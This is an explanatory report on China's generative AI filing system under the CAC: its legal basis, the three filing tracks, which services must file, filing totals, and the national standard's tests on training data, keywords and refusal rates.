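# China's generative AI filing system as a check on company claims

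## The filing system and its legal basis

Under China's generative AI filing system, companies put their AI services on record with the state, in many cases before the public may use them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC; 国家网信办), the country's internet regulator, runs the system. The Chinese word for filing, *beian* (备案), means entering something in an official record, and Chinese agencies used filing long before anyone applied it to algorithms. The present system for chatbots, image generators and similar services began in August 2023, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect.

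The Chinese state's checks on a company's claim that its model meets the rules vary by product. For a video app's recommendation feed, officials mostly review an online form. For a new chatbot open to the public, they also read the company's report on its own tests and question the model through test accounts, and they can delay the launch until the answers satisfy them. For an app that only calls a model someone else has filed, a provincial office keeps a record. The written law covers only some of these checks, mostly the less demanding ones.

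The central CAC issues the rules, accepts model filings and publishes the results. Provincial CAC offices deal with companies directly and receive their papers. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of the Standardization Administration of China (TC260) writes the technical standards that applicants work from. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates the telecoms industry and co-signed the AI rules, but it does not run the filing system.

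### From news sites to chatbots

The oldest rules behind the filing system do not concern AI. In 2017 the CAC told online news services to assess the security of any new technology or function that could change how news reached the public, and to send it the report for review, according to Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, a law firm's guide from 2023. In November 2018 the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry, extended the duty to all online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability", roughly those through which people can spread views or organise. The 2018 text is dated 15 November and took effect on 30 November, according to Sabio's *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services*.

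Under the 2018 provisions, a company must assess itself when it launches such a service, when new technology or a jump in users changes the service's influence on opinion, when unlawful content has spread on it, or when the authorities tell it to in writing. The company uploads its report to a government platform, and officials may then inspect on site. DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) points out that the provisions made companies inspect themselves without banning any new content. Zhong Lun reported in 2023 that, in practice, the police handled most of these assessments and usually finished within a month.

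"Security assessment" translates *anquan pinggu* (安全评估). *Anquan* covers both safety (the product does no harm) and security (nobody breaks into it or subverts it), so translators have to choose one. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) calls the same national standard "Basic Safety Requirements" in its main text and "Basic Security Requirements" in its appendix. Chinese internet law also uses *anquan* for content security, meaning that a service does not spread material the state forbids. An official who says that a model has passed its *anquan* assessment may therefore mean that it gives acceptable answers on politics, while a foreign listener who hears "safety" may think the assessment covered risks such as bioweapons.

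The algorithm registry came next. The CAC, MIIT and two other agencies signed rules on recommendation algorithms on 31 December 2021, which took effect on 1 March 2022. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) attributes the rules to official alarm at the news app Toutiao, whose algorithm weakened the Communist Party's control over which stories readers saw. The rules do not use the term "artificial intelligence", but they created the registry on which the later AI rules depend. Under Article 24, a provider whose algorithm meets the public-opinion test must enter it in an online system within ten working days after starting the service. The entry consists of the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. Article 27 separately requires the same providers to carry out a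 security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions", but does not name those provisions.

Rules on "deep synthesis", the use of deep learning to generate or alter text, images, sound and video, followed on 10 January 2023. Sheehan reports that technology companies had promoted the term as a milder word than "deepfakes". The new rules repeated both duties and extended them to "technical supporters", firms that supply the technology to other firms, so one model can have two entries. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once as the provider of a consumer app and website and once as technical supporter for business customers, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. That article, written under the pseudonym Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers from April to June 2024. Since deep synthesis and generative AI are largely the same thing,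 most generative models entered the algorithm registry under these rules rather than the later ones written for them.

### Article 17 and the procedure it leaves out

In April 2023, the CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures. Article 6 of the draft would have made providers declare a security assessment to the CAC before launching any generative product to the public. Seven agencies, led by the CAC, issued the final version on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August. It replaced that declaration requirement with Article 17, which applies only to services that meet the public-opinion test. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and file their algorithms under the 2022 recommendation rules.

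Read literally, this adds very little. The filing duty refers back to a rule that lets companies file after launch. The assessment duty repeats the open-ended phrase from 2022, which Zhong Lun thought could mean either that the 2018 self-assessment is enough or that companies must also meet any other requirements the state has made or will make. Neither duty, as worded, requires officials to question a model before the public may use it.

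Zhong Lun reported that during 2023, even as the Measures were being drafted, developers of large models had to submit assessment reports to the CAC that normally ran to over a hundred pages, far beyond the forms of the 2018 procedure. The firm called this "Security Assessment 2.0" and noted that it had no clear statutory basis. Some had taken Article 6 of the April draft to be its basis, but the practice continued after the final text dropped that wording.

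By spring 2024, lawyers Bit Wise interviewed were describing a "dual registration system". A company typically completed the ordinary algorithm filing, which was largely a formality. If its product was open to the public, it then went through a harder procedure, giving the provincial office test accounts and adjusting the model repeatedly until the CAC was satisfied. The lawyers called this second procedure "large model registration", a name the regulator did not use. One said of the legal position, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." The lawyers contradicted each other on basic points, such as whether the company or the CAC starts the process, and whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the paperwork to Beijing.

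The published documents support the lawyers' account. Pi and colleagues reviewed the rules, templates and manuals and found that a CAC manual fully defines the algorithm filing, but that the offline part of model filing, which consists of consultations and tests with local CAC offices, has no explicit legal basis. The procedure can still be lawful, because "relevant state provisions" can be read broadly and Article 17 plausibly gives the CAC the power to demand a thorough assessment. But the law does not publicly describe how officials use that power, including which tests they run, how long they may take and what counts as a pass. The CAC can therefore tighten or relax the procedure without amending the law, so "filed under the Interim Measures" may not mean the same check in 2023 as in 2026. This also helps explain why scholars disagree on whether filing is a registration or in effect a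 licence.

### Three tracks

The result is three procedures with confusingly similar names.

| Track | Typical case | Who handles it | What officials do | Where the procedure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | A recommendation feed; AI technology supplied to other firms | The CAC, through its online registry | Check the submission | The 2022 rules and a CAC manual |
| Model filing | A company's own chatbot or image generator, open to the public | A provincial CAC office and the central CAC | Read the file, consult the company, test the model | Article 17, technical standards and practice |
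| Local registration | An app that calls a model already filed by someone else | A provincial CAC office | Record it | CAC notices |

A company with its own public chatbot normally goes through both algorithm filing and model filing, and appears in two separate official lists. Being in the algorithm registry is therefore weak evidence that anyone in government has tried the product. Registration can also bring a subsidy. Pi and colleagues cite one in Shenzhen of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

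The CAC has become more open about the other two tracks. In 2024 Bit Wise could find only one official hint of a separate procedure for generative models, which was that the CAC published those filings apart from the algorithm registry. 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the regulator's notice of 20 November 2026, describes both tracks. Generative services file with the national CAC, while applications that directly call the capabilities of a filed model, through a programming interface or otherwise, register with the local office. By the end of October 2026 there were 1,245 filings and 955 registrations. An application already online must also show its users which filed or registered service it relies on, with the model's name and its number.

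Local registration has even less basis in legal text than model filing, since Article 17 does not mention it. It is also the least demanding check. Pi and colleagues describe it as record-keeping without prior substantive approval, so any assurance a registered app offers comes mainly from the filing of its underlying model.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Interim Measures appear to be unchanged since they were issued, although the framework around them has changed. In its November 2026 notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办) still cited them, under their 2023 title, as the basis for filing. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a 2 September report by the state news agency Xinhua, also presented the August 2023 rules as part of the current framework.

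One legal basis is in the Cybersecurity Law, a statute of the national legislature. Chinese law ranks such statutes above regulations of the State Council, the central government's cabinet, which in turn rank above the rules of single agencies. The recommendation rules, the deep-synthesis rules and the Interim Measures are all in the lowest rank. They bind companies but need a basis in higher-ranking law. In *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, 方 calls the Cybersecurity Law the main higher-level basis for rules on online content. The legislature amended it on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, adding AI to the law for the first time.

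The new Article 20 is mostly about promotion. 环球网's *新修订的网络安全法今起施行 加大对违法行为处罚力度* (2026), a news report from the day the amended law took effect, quotes a passage that commits the state to support basic AI research and work on key technologies such as algorithms, and to build up training data and computing power. The article also covers monitoring and assessing risks and supervising AI security, but in general terms. It brings AI into a national statute but does not include the filing procedure.

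In July 2026, the CAC proposed rewriting the State Council's general regulation on internet information services, which dates from 2000, and took comments until 2 August. The text would grow from 27 articles to 94 and absorb duties now spread across dozens of narrower rules, including those on recommendation algorithms and generative AI, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026). Article 4, printed in 国家网信办's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), keeps the existing division of labour, under which the CAC supervises content, the telecoms authority controls market access and the police deal with cybercrime.

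The draft would also move the security assessment for services with public-opinion attributes into a higher-ranking regulation. But according to the state broadcaster's summary, 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), providers would again have to assess themselves "in accordance with relevant state provisions", which would leave the procedure as vague as before. The draft adds a section on "intelligent information services", and the official summary carried by 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) lists a stronger response to larger security risks from AI among the aims.

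The CAC and its partner agencies have kept adding rules for particular uses of AI. Labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Measures on human-like interactive services, meaning AI that imitates a personality and keeps up an emotional exchange with its user, followed on 15 July 2026. A translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), lists five issuing agencies, headed by the CAC. These products go through the existing filing process. Among the 133 services that completed model filing in September and October 2026, the CAC (国家网信办) counted one human-like service and three that run on the phone itself.

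In 2025 TC260's requirements for generative AI services became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. It is formally only a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for model filing. On 15 July 2026 TC260's secretariat issued a draft method for sorting AI applications into security classes and grades. Mok (2026) summarises it in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications (Draft for Comments)*. A lawyer had told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC could hardly keep up with filing applications and was considering a similar approach, with full review for high-risk models only. It is unclear whether the CAC will use the new grades for that purpose.

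In April 2026, 解, 任 and 周 (2026) judged in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law-firm overview of the rules since 2022, that the regulatory system had basically taken shape. That judgment may have been premature. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up work on a comprehensive AI Law, according to the industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, 2026). The same issue reported a planned standard on the security of AI agents that would be mandatory, unlike the one for generative services. China had enacted no standalone AI law as of 15 August, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The duty to file a chatbot rests on one article of an interim measure until China enacts such a law or the State Council adopts the July draft.

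## Which AI systems must be filed and which fall outside

A company must file a generative AI service in China if it offers the service to the public there and the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability". The first condition comes from Article 2 of the Interim Measures, which covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. The second comes from Article 17. By most accounts, officials interpret the second condition so broadly that nearly every service open to the public meets it, so the hard cases depend on who counts as the public.

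### The public-opinion trigger

The Interim Measures do not define the trigger for filing, and neither do the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (August 2023), 解 and 赵, two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, looked for a definition in the 2018 provisions on security assessment. Those provisions list formats such as forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, short video, live streaming and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one). They also cover any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity.

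A chatbot that answers one person at a time doesn't fit this list well, since its users are not publishing anything. But 解 and 赵 advised clients to read the trigger broadly. In their experience, a service could meet it if its direct or indirect audience was fairly open and unspecified, or if users could comment, leave messages or post.

Later accounts go further. *AI企业出海（二）*, a guide from the same firm (刘, 段 and colleagues, 2026), treats any offer of text, image, code, audio or video generation to the public as enough to require filing. Pi and colleagues likewise found that in practice filing covers all public-facing AI services, including programming interfaces open to users, wherever the developer is based. Code generators are covered even though they have very little to do with public opinion, so the phrase about public opinion no longer excludes much. These are interpretations by lawyers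 and scholars, though, and the CAC could narrow the requirement without changing its wording.

| System | Does filing apply? | How certain is that? |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Yes, model filing | Very: rule and practice agree |
| App calling a filed model | Local registration instead | Very: CAC notices describe it |
| Enterprise tool | Depends on whether it reaches the public | Moderately: lawyers' reading |
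| On-device phone assistant | Yes, model filing | Very, since July 2026 |
| Companion chatbot | Yes, and further rules apply | Very, since July 2026 |
| Internal research model | No | Very: Article 2 exempts it |
| Weights posted for download | Apparently not for the posting itself | Moderately: inferred from the wording |
| Service sold only abroad | No | Fairly: follows from Article 2 |
| Government or military system | Apparently not, if internal | Moderately for government, poorly for the military |

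### Services that reach the Chinese public

A company that opens its own chatbot to anyone in China clearly has to file it. Calling the product a test version does not reliably avoid the duty, because 解 and 赵 warned that a beta test may already count as a public service, especially once it has many users. Foreign products are also covered if they serve people in China. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the licences they needed in China, and cited the deep-synthesis rules.

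An app that directly calls a filed model goes through local registration, which is lighter than filing. According to a guide from the Guangzhou city government, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, registration is for apps that serve the public in China and meet the same public-opinion trigger as filing. An app built on an unfiled foreign model would not qualify. It is less clear at what point a company that retrains a filed model for its own purposes is no longer "directly" calling it.

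Enterprise tools are harder to classify. Article 2 exempts a company that uses a model only to help its own staff. The April 2023 draft did not clearly exempt this use. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*, credit public comments with the change, which eased the burden on developers during research and reassured firms that wanted to use AI internally.

Selling to businesses does not by itself put the seller outside the rules. 解 and 赵 looked at what the customer does with the product. If a bank buys a model and offers it to customers through a customer-service window, the public is using it. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (2026), a Chinese compliance guide, also counts anyone who offers generative AI through a programming interface as a provider. So a supplier may have to file even if it never deals with the final user. It may also need a separate algorithm filing as a "technical supporter" under the deep-synthesis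 rules. The strongest case for falling outside model filing is a model installed on one customer's servers for that customer's employees.

It was also unclear whether phone assistants that run on the handset had to be filed, because a user's question may never reach a company's server. The CAC settled this in practice on 15 July 2026, when it announced filings for seven on-device services under the Interim Measures, as 第一财经's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) reported. They were Apple Intelligence, Samsung Galaxy AI and services from Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) called them the first models the regulator had cleared specifically for smartphones. Three more followed in September, including one named YOYO Claw, according to 第一财经's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026). Although the notices refer specifically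 to phones, the same reasoning would seem to cover an assistant that ships with a laptop. The CAC has not announced a separate category for those.

Companion chatbots need a model filing like any other public chatbot, and the July 2026 measures on human-like interactive services add further duties. According to an overview of the rules by 解, 任 and 周, those measures cover virtual partners and AI counselling but not ordinary customer service, question answering or work assistants. A provider must assess its service and send the report to the provincial CAC office when it launches the service or adds human-like functions, and again when new technology changes the service substantially. It must also do so when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when it may endanger national security or the public interest. The public-opinion trigger has no user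 threshold, so a chatbot with a few hundred users can meet it.

### Systems with no public users in China

Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. The exemption applies however capable the model is and however much computing power went into training it. A laboratory may therefore train a very capable model, keep it for its own researchers and use it to write the company's code without having to file the model.

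Trial measures on the ethics review of AI research, which took effect in March 2026, do cover some of this work. They apply to companies as well as universities and hospitals. As 解, 任 and 周 describe them, an institution's own ethics committee carries out the first review and reports each year to a national platform. Outside experts must then re-examine certain high-risk projects, including models able to steer public consciousness and highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings. A powerful general model might fall into one of these groups, but in this description capability alone does not trigger the second review. Projects can skip that review if they have already completed a filing or registration that included an ethics review.

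A service sold only abroad is also clearly outside, because its users are not the public in China. A company with customers on both sides of the border would have to file only what it offers at home. Export law may still apply, as 刘, 段 and colleagues point out, because China's catalogue of restricted technologies includes speech synthesis, voice interaction and personalised recommendation. A company may need a licence from the provincial commerce authority before it lets a foreign partner use a base model, or moves source code and training frameworks to servers abroad. That licensing procedure controls who obtains Chinese technology and does not involve the tests that the CAC runs on a chatbot.

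The rules are less clear on government use, since Article 2 does not list government offices or the armed forces among the exempt bodies. An agency that gives a model only to its own officials is not serving the public, so it seems not to have to file. Such use is common. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had built localised versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems, according to a report cited in *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). A city's chatbot for residents does serve the public, so the duty would apply to it, at least on the wording. The rules give no more specific guidance on military use. Pi and colleagues describe the whole system as one for private enterprises and other companies, so the CAC's files are unlikely to hold anything on military models.

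### The totals and what they count

The CAC's running totals show how quickly the system has grown.

| Date | Services filed | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – |
| April 2025 | 346 | – |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| February 2026 | 796 | – |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The April 2025 figure comes from *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, by the independent researcher Hogue-Spears, and the February 2026 figure comes from the guide by 刘, 段 and colleagues. The June 2025 figures in both columns come from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reprints the notice for June 2026, and 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports the August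 count. The last row comes from the 国家网信办 notice of 20 November.

Registrations rose by about 60% between the end of June and the end of October 2026, while filings rose by 26%. Much of the recent growth is therefore in apps built on models that someone else had already filed.

The totals are also an imperfect measure of how many companies were legally required to file, because local governments pay companies that do. The compliance guide lists dozens of these subsidies. Jiaxing, a city in Zhejiang province, gives a company 1 million yuan for completing a model filing. Beijing's Shijingshan district covers up to 30% of computing costs for developers of filed models, to a maximum of 10 million yuan. These subsidies give a company good reason to file even if its product barely meets the trigger.

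The algorithm registry is a separate, much larger list. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025, about seven times the number of model filings three months later. The registry is larger mainly because it includes suppliers of AI technology, which make up a fifth of it, and because it records individual algorithms, so a large company appears many times. Tencent has 33 entries and ByteDance 23. Recommendation feeds, search tools and other non-generative systems explain only some of the difference, since generative AI accounts for nearly 88% of the entries. Adding the two totals would count most public chatbots twice.

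### Weights posted for download

Publishing a model's weights, the parameters that determine its answers, lets anyone with enough computing power run or retrain the model without using the developer's app or programming interface. Publication does not appear to require a model filing, because the Interim Measures regulate the provision of services that generate content, and a file on a download site is not obviously such a service. This reading rests on the wording of the measures and on how releases have gone so far, since the CAC does not seem to have ruled on the point. The developer must still file any chatbot it runs on the model in China, and a Chinese company that builds a public product on the downloaded weights has its own duty to file or register. One could argue that the publisher is a technical supporter under the deep-synthesis rules, but that would lead only to an algorithm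 filing.

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had just two entries in the algorithm registry that November. The first appeared in the batch published in June 2024, seven months before R1's release, so it cannot have described the finished model and does not show that the authorities knew about R1 then. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, V3 in December, R1 in January 2025 and a revised V3 in March. The company may have updated its entries during this period, as the rules require when filed information changes. The public list would not necessarily show an update, because it contains only basic details such as the algorithm's name, type and purpose, the company, the product and a filing number.

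Meanwhile, the weights were spreading through downloads that leave no record with the CAC. Models from Chinese developers made up 17.1% of all downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, slightly more than models from American developers. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese originals. Meinhardt and colleagues caution that nobody fully knows where such models end up, because users can run them on any suitable machine.

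In mid-2026 two stronger models took the same route, the Beijing company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and its rival Moonshot's Kimi K3. Hogue-Spears placed Kimi K3 near the top of benchmarks for coding and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps on its own. Both models came out after the American company Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model for fear of its hacking ability. Even so, a contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written that July, thought that both releases had gone ahead "seemingly" without close scrutiny, and that the government did not appear to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities.

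The word "seemingly" marks this as an outsider's impression. Neither ChinaTalk nor Hogue-Spears documents any official test of the two models before release, or any decision not to test them. The same contributor wrote that developers are in regular informal contact with regulators and would probably seek informal approval before releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. This is a reasonable guess about future models, but it is not evidence that Z.ai or Moonshot asked anyone about these two.

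Reporting is firmer on contact about another subject, foreign access to Chinese technology. According to Hogue-Spears, the Ministry of Commerce held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 on limiting foreign use of their strongest models, and the talks also covered models not yet released. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report of 7 July that regulators were considering such limits. Moonshot, which published Kimi K3 that month, is not among the companies named. The talks took place outside the filing system, but they show that officials can discuss an unreleased model with its developer when they want to.

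A company has to file only if it plans to offer a service to the Chinese public, and Hogue-Spears sums up the Interim Measures as regulating "the service, not the model". Once a file is open, officials also examine the model itself, including, according to Pi and colleagues, its training data and how far its developer can control it. Because the duty to file depends on the service, one model may be used in dozens of filed and registered products, or in none. Training runs and the computing clusters they ran on have no files of their own, which limits what the government could declare to other states from the CAC's records.

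## What companies submit and test themselves

A company that wants to open its own chatbot to the Chinese public usually prepares two filings. The algorithm filing consists of an online form and a few uploaded documents. The model filing is a set of papers, stamped with the company seal, that the company delivers to the provincial CAC office. The most important of these papers is the security self-assessment, in which the company reports on tests that it wrote, ran and marked itself. Officials later run their own tests, but they start from the company's papers, and the public sees very little of them.

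### The algorithm filing form

The online form asks about the company, the algorithm and the product. In the first part, the company uploads its business licence, its website or app registration, and identity documents for its legal representative and for the employee responsible for the algorithm. It also signs a letter of commitment and describes how it manages algorithm security. The authorities must approve this part before the company can file an algorithm, according to the Guangzhou city guide.

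In the algorithm part, the company describes its data, model, operating strategy and risk controls. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, worked out some of the questions from screenshots in the registry's user manual. Companies had to name each open-source and self-built data set they had trained on and give its source. They also had to state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. Sheehan and Du concluded that registration apparently did not give the government direct access to algorithms or their code, contrary to what some observers had assumed.

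The company also uploads a self-assessment based on a CAC template for its type of algorithm. Pi and colleagues list seven templates, for personalised recommendation, search, content filtering, ranking, scheduling, generative AI supplied to other companies, and generative AI offered directly to users. In all seven, the company must explain how it limits risks and protects users' rights. The templates for recommendation, search and ranking also cover the diversity of content, and the scheduling template covers how the company evaluates the system's decisions. Only the two generative AI templates cover data security. A company that offers generative AI directly to users must also explain how it keeps harmful content off its service, but the supplier template doesn't require this.

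In the product part of the form, a provider lists the product's functions, how users reach them, monthly active users, personalisation controls and protections for minors. A technical supporter instead describes the service it supplies and who its customers are. Before submitting the form, the company ticks a box promising that everything in it is true.

Little of this becomes public beyond the basic details in the registry's list, such as the algorithm's name and purpose. Companies also write a short public explanation of how the algorithm works, but it may contain very little. In 2022, Weibo's entry for its "hot search" list said that the algorithm added up search, discussion and dissemination popularity and multiplied the total by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du thought an outsider could essentially have guessed this. *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (刘田龙, 2025), a Chinese law article, criticises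 the unclear limits on what companies must file and the lack of a proper mechanism for publishing it.

For each model filing, the CAC publishes the company's name, the service's name and a filing number. The self-assessment, test questions and training data details stay confidential. A foreign government can therefore use the public lists to confirm that a filing exists, but it cannot see what the company claimed in it.

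### The papers for model filing

The model filing begins with an application form. The compliance guide, which describes practice up to December 2025, says the form covers the model's functions, intended users and settings, the source and size of its training data, and the computing power that runs the service. The company must state whether it built on a model that someone else had already filed. It also summarises its test results, including how often the model refuses to answer. Five attachments follow:

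- The **security self-assessment** covers the training data, the model and the safeguards, and concludes with the main remaining risks and the company's ability to handle them.
- The **service agreement** sets out the rights and duties of the company and its users, including privacy, complaints and liability.
- The **annotation rules** tell the people who label training data how to do so, with examples.
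- The **blocked-keyword list** contains the terms that the service uses to catch forbidden material.
- The **test questions** are the ones the company used to measure its model's answers and refusals.

Some provinces ask for more, such as a statement on the origin of the training data or letters appointing the heads of security and technology. The compliance guide allows five months for preparation: one for sorting data, two for training, and two for adjusting the model and adding filters. A company whose app only calls a filed model skips the self-assessment but still submits keywords and test questions.

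### The standard and its 31 risks

*Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), a standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, sets out the tests that a self-assessment should report. The standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, was published on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the full text into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The drafting organisations include companies subject to the standard, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as well as universities, the national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the police ministry.

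The standard defines acceptable content through a list of 31 risks in five groups. The groups do not get equal attention.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum keywords per risk | Minimum general test questions per risk | Minimum questions to refuse per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 200 | 50 | 20 |
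| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | None | 20 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | None | 20 | None |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | None | 20 | None |

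The standard sets its strictest requirements for the first group, which includes most of the political offences. It requires the same number of questions about discrimination, but half as many keywords. The questions a model must refuse need not include any about copyright or privacy. CSET, which translated the May 2024 draft, judged that it was mainly about preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. The final version has much more on data and privacy, but its quotas for keywords and questions still prioritise political content.

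The quotas also leave companies a lot of choice. The general bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, but the minimums for each risk add up to only 1,130. The keyword minimums add up to 2,500 of the required 10,000. A company may choose the rest freely, including easy questions, as long as it covers every risk.

### Checks on training data

Before collecting training data, a company must sample each proposed source, such as a website, a data supplier or an open-source data set, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". That term covers the first four groups of risks. After collection, the company samples the data again and may not train on any source that exceeds the same limit. The standard does not specify the size of these samples.

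The company must then be able to show where its data came from. It needs a licence for open-source data, a contract for purchased data, a record of users' permission for their own messages, and collection records for data it gathered itself. It may not take material from sites that forbid automated collection. Every language and every type of data, such as text or images, must have several sources. A company that uses foreign data must combine it with domestic data in "reasonable" proportions, which the standard does not define.

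The company must filter all the data before training. It then checks the filtered data by having people read a sample and by running software over a larger one. The table lists the sampling checks on training data and the minimum sample size for each. "No set sample" means that TC260-003, the 2024 document that the standard replaced, had a rule on the subject but did not set a sample size.

| Check | Sample | Pass mark | In TC260-003 (2024) |
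|---|---|---|---|
| Records of source screening | 10% of records | No source above the 5% limit collected or used | No set sample |
| Open-source licences | 10% of data sets | All in order | No set sample |
| Self-collected data | 1,000 items for collection records, 100 of them also for forbidden collection | All in order | No set sample |
| Purchased data | 10% of transactions | All in order | No set sample |
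| Users' messages | 10% or 1,000 items | Permission for all | No set sample |
| Data known to contain personal information | 10% or 1,000 items | Consent or another legal basis for all | No set sample |
| All training data, searched for personal information | 4,000 items | Consent or another legal basis wherever it appears | No set sample |
| Content read by people | 4,000 items of each type of data | 96% free of listed risks | 4,000 items in total |
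| Content checked by software | 10% of each type of data | 98% free of listed risks | 10% in total |

Sensitive personal information, such as medical records, needs separate consent. The company runs the same two checks on it as on other personal information, with the same sample sizes.

Some of these pass marks look very hard to meet. A model trained on billions of web pages will have absorbed many names and personal details, and one item without a legal basis in a sample of 4,000 is enough to fail. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubted that China could enforce the stricter rules on personal data and copyright, given fierce competition and how quickly companies release models. Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that Chinese lawyers had said much the same about the draft's rules on copyright and tracing data. In April 2024, Alibaba publicly asked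 regulators to relax controls on training data and rely more on controlling what models produce.

The standard also requires people who label data to take training and pass a test, and nobody may review their own work. A company must check at least ten sets of task records to confirm that nobody did. For labels that teach the model a skill, spot checks of each batch are enough, but the company must throw out a batch if the checks find illegal content. For labels that teach the model to avoid the listed risks, a reviewer must approve every item. The 2024 document required labelling rules for all 31 risks, but the national standard makes this optional.

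### Checks on the model's answers

A company needs four tools to test the model itself. The first is a keyword library, which it must update weekly, for catching forbidden terms. The second is a set of classifiers, smaller models that sort text or images into categories. The classifiers must cover all 31 risks, but the standard sets no accuracy requirement for them, although companies may use them both to clean the training data and to judge the finished model. The other two are question banks, one for testing answers in general and one for testing refusals, and companies must update both monthly.

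The general bank contains at least 2,000 questions. The company draws at least 1,000 and has people judge the model's answers, then draws at least 1,000 for a second test judged by software. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of the 31 risks, so a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000.

The test covers the model's output before any filtering, since the standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, without further processing. This may explain why the pass mark seems lenient given the system's emphasis on political content. The finished service also has keyword blocks and other filters, which should catch some of the 10% of answers allowed to fail. The pass mark does not show how many bad answers get past those filters, and the standard sets no separate pass mark for the filtered service.

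The refusal bank has two parts, each with at least 500 questions. The first contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. The company tests the model on at least 300 of these, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn. The second part contains questions the model should answer. The company again draws at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them.

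The test questions that a model should answer are meant to stop companies from passing by making their models refuse everything sensitive. There must be at least 20 of these questions on each of 13 subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups, "heroic martyrs", gender and health. A company with a specialised model, such as one for engineering drawings, may leave out subjects that the model doesn't deal with, but must then move them to the questions that the model should refuse.

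All these tests consist of single questions and answers. Bit Wise points out that the draft standard did not require red teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into giving a forbidden answer. The final version does not require it either, though it does tell companies to monitor users' inputs for attacks once the service is running. It also does not tell companies to keep their test questions separate from their training questions. One safety measure it suggests is to build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again.

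### What changed between 2024 and 2025

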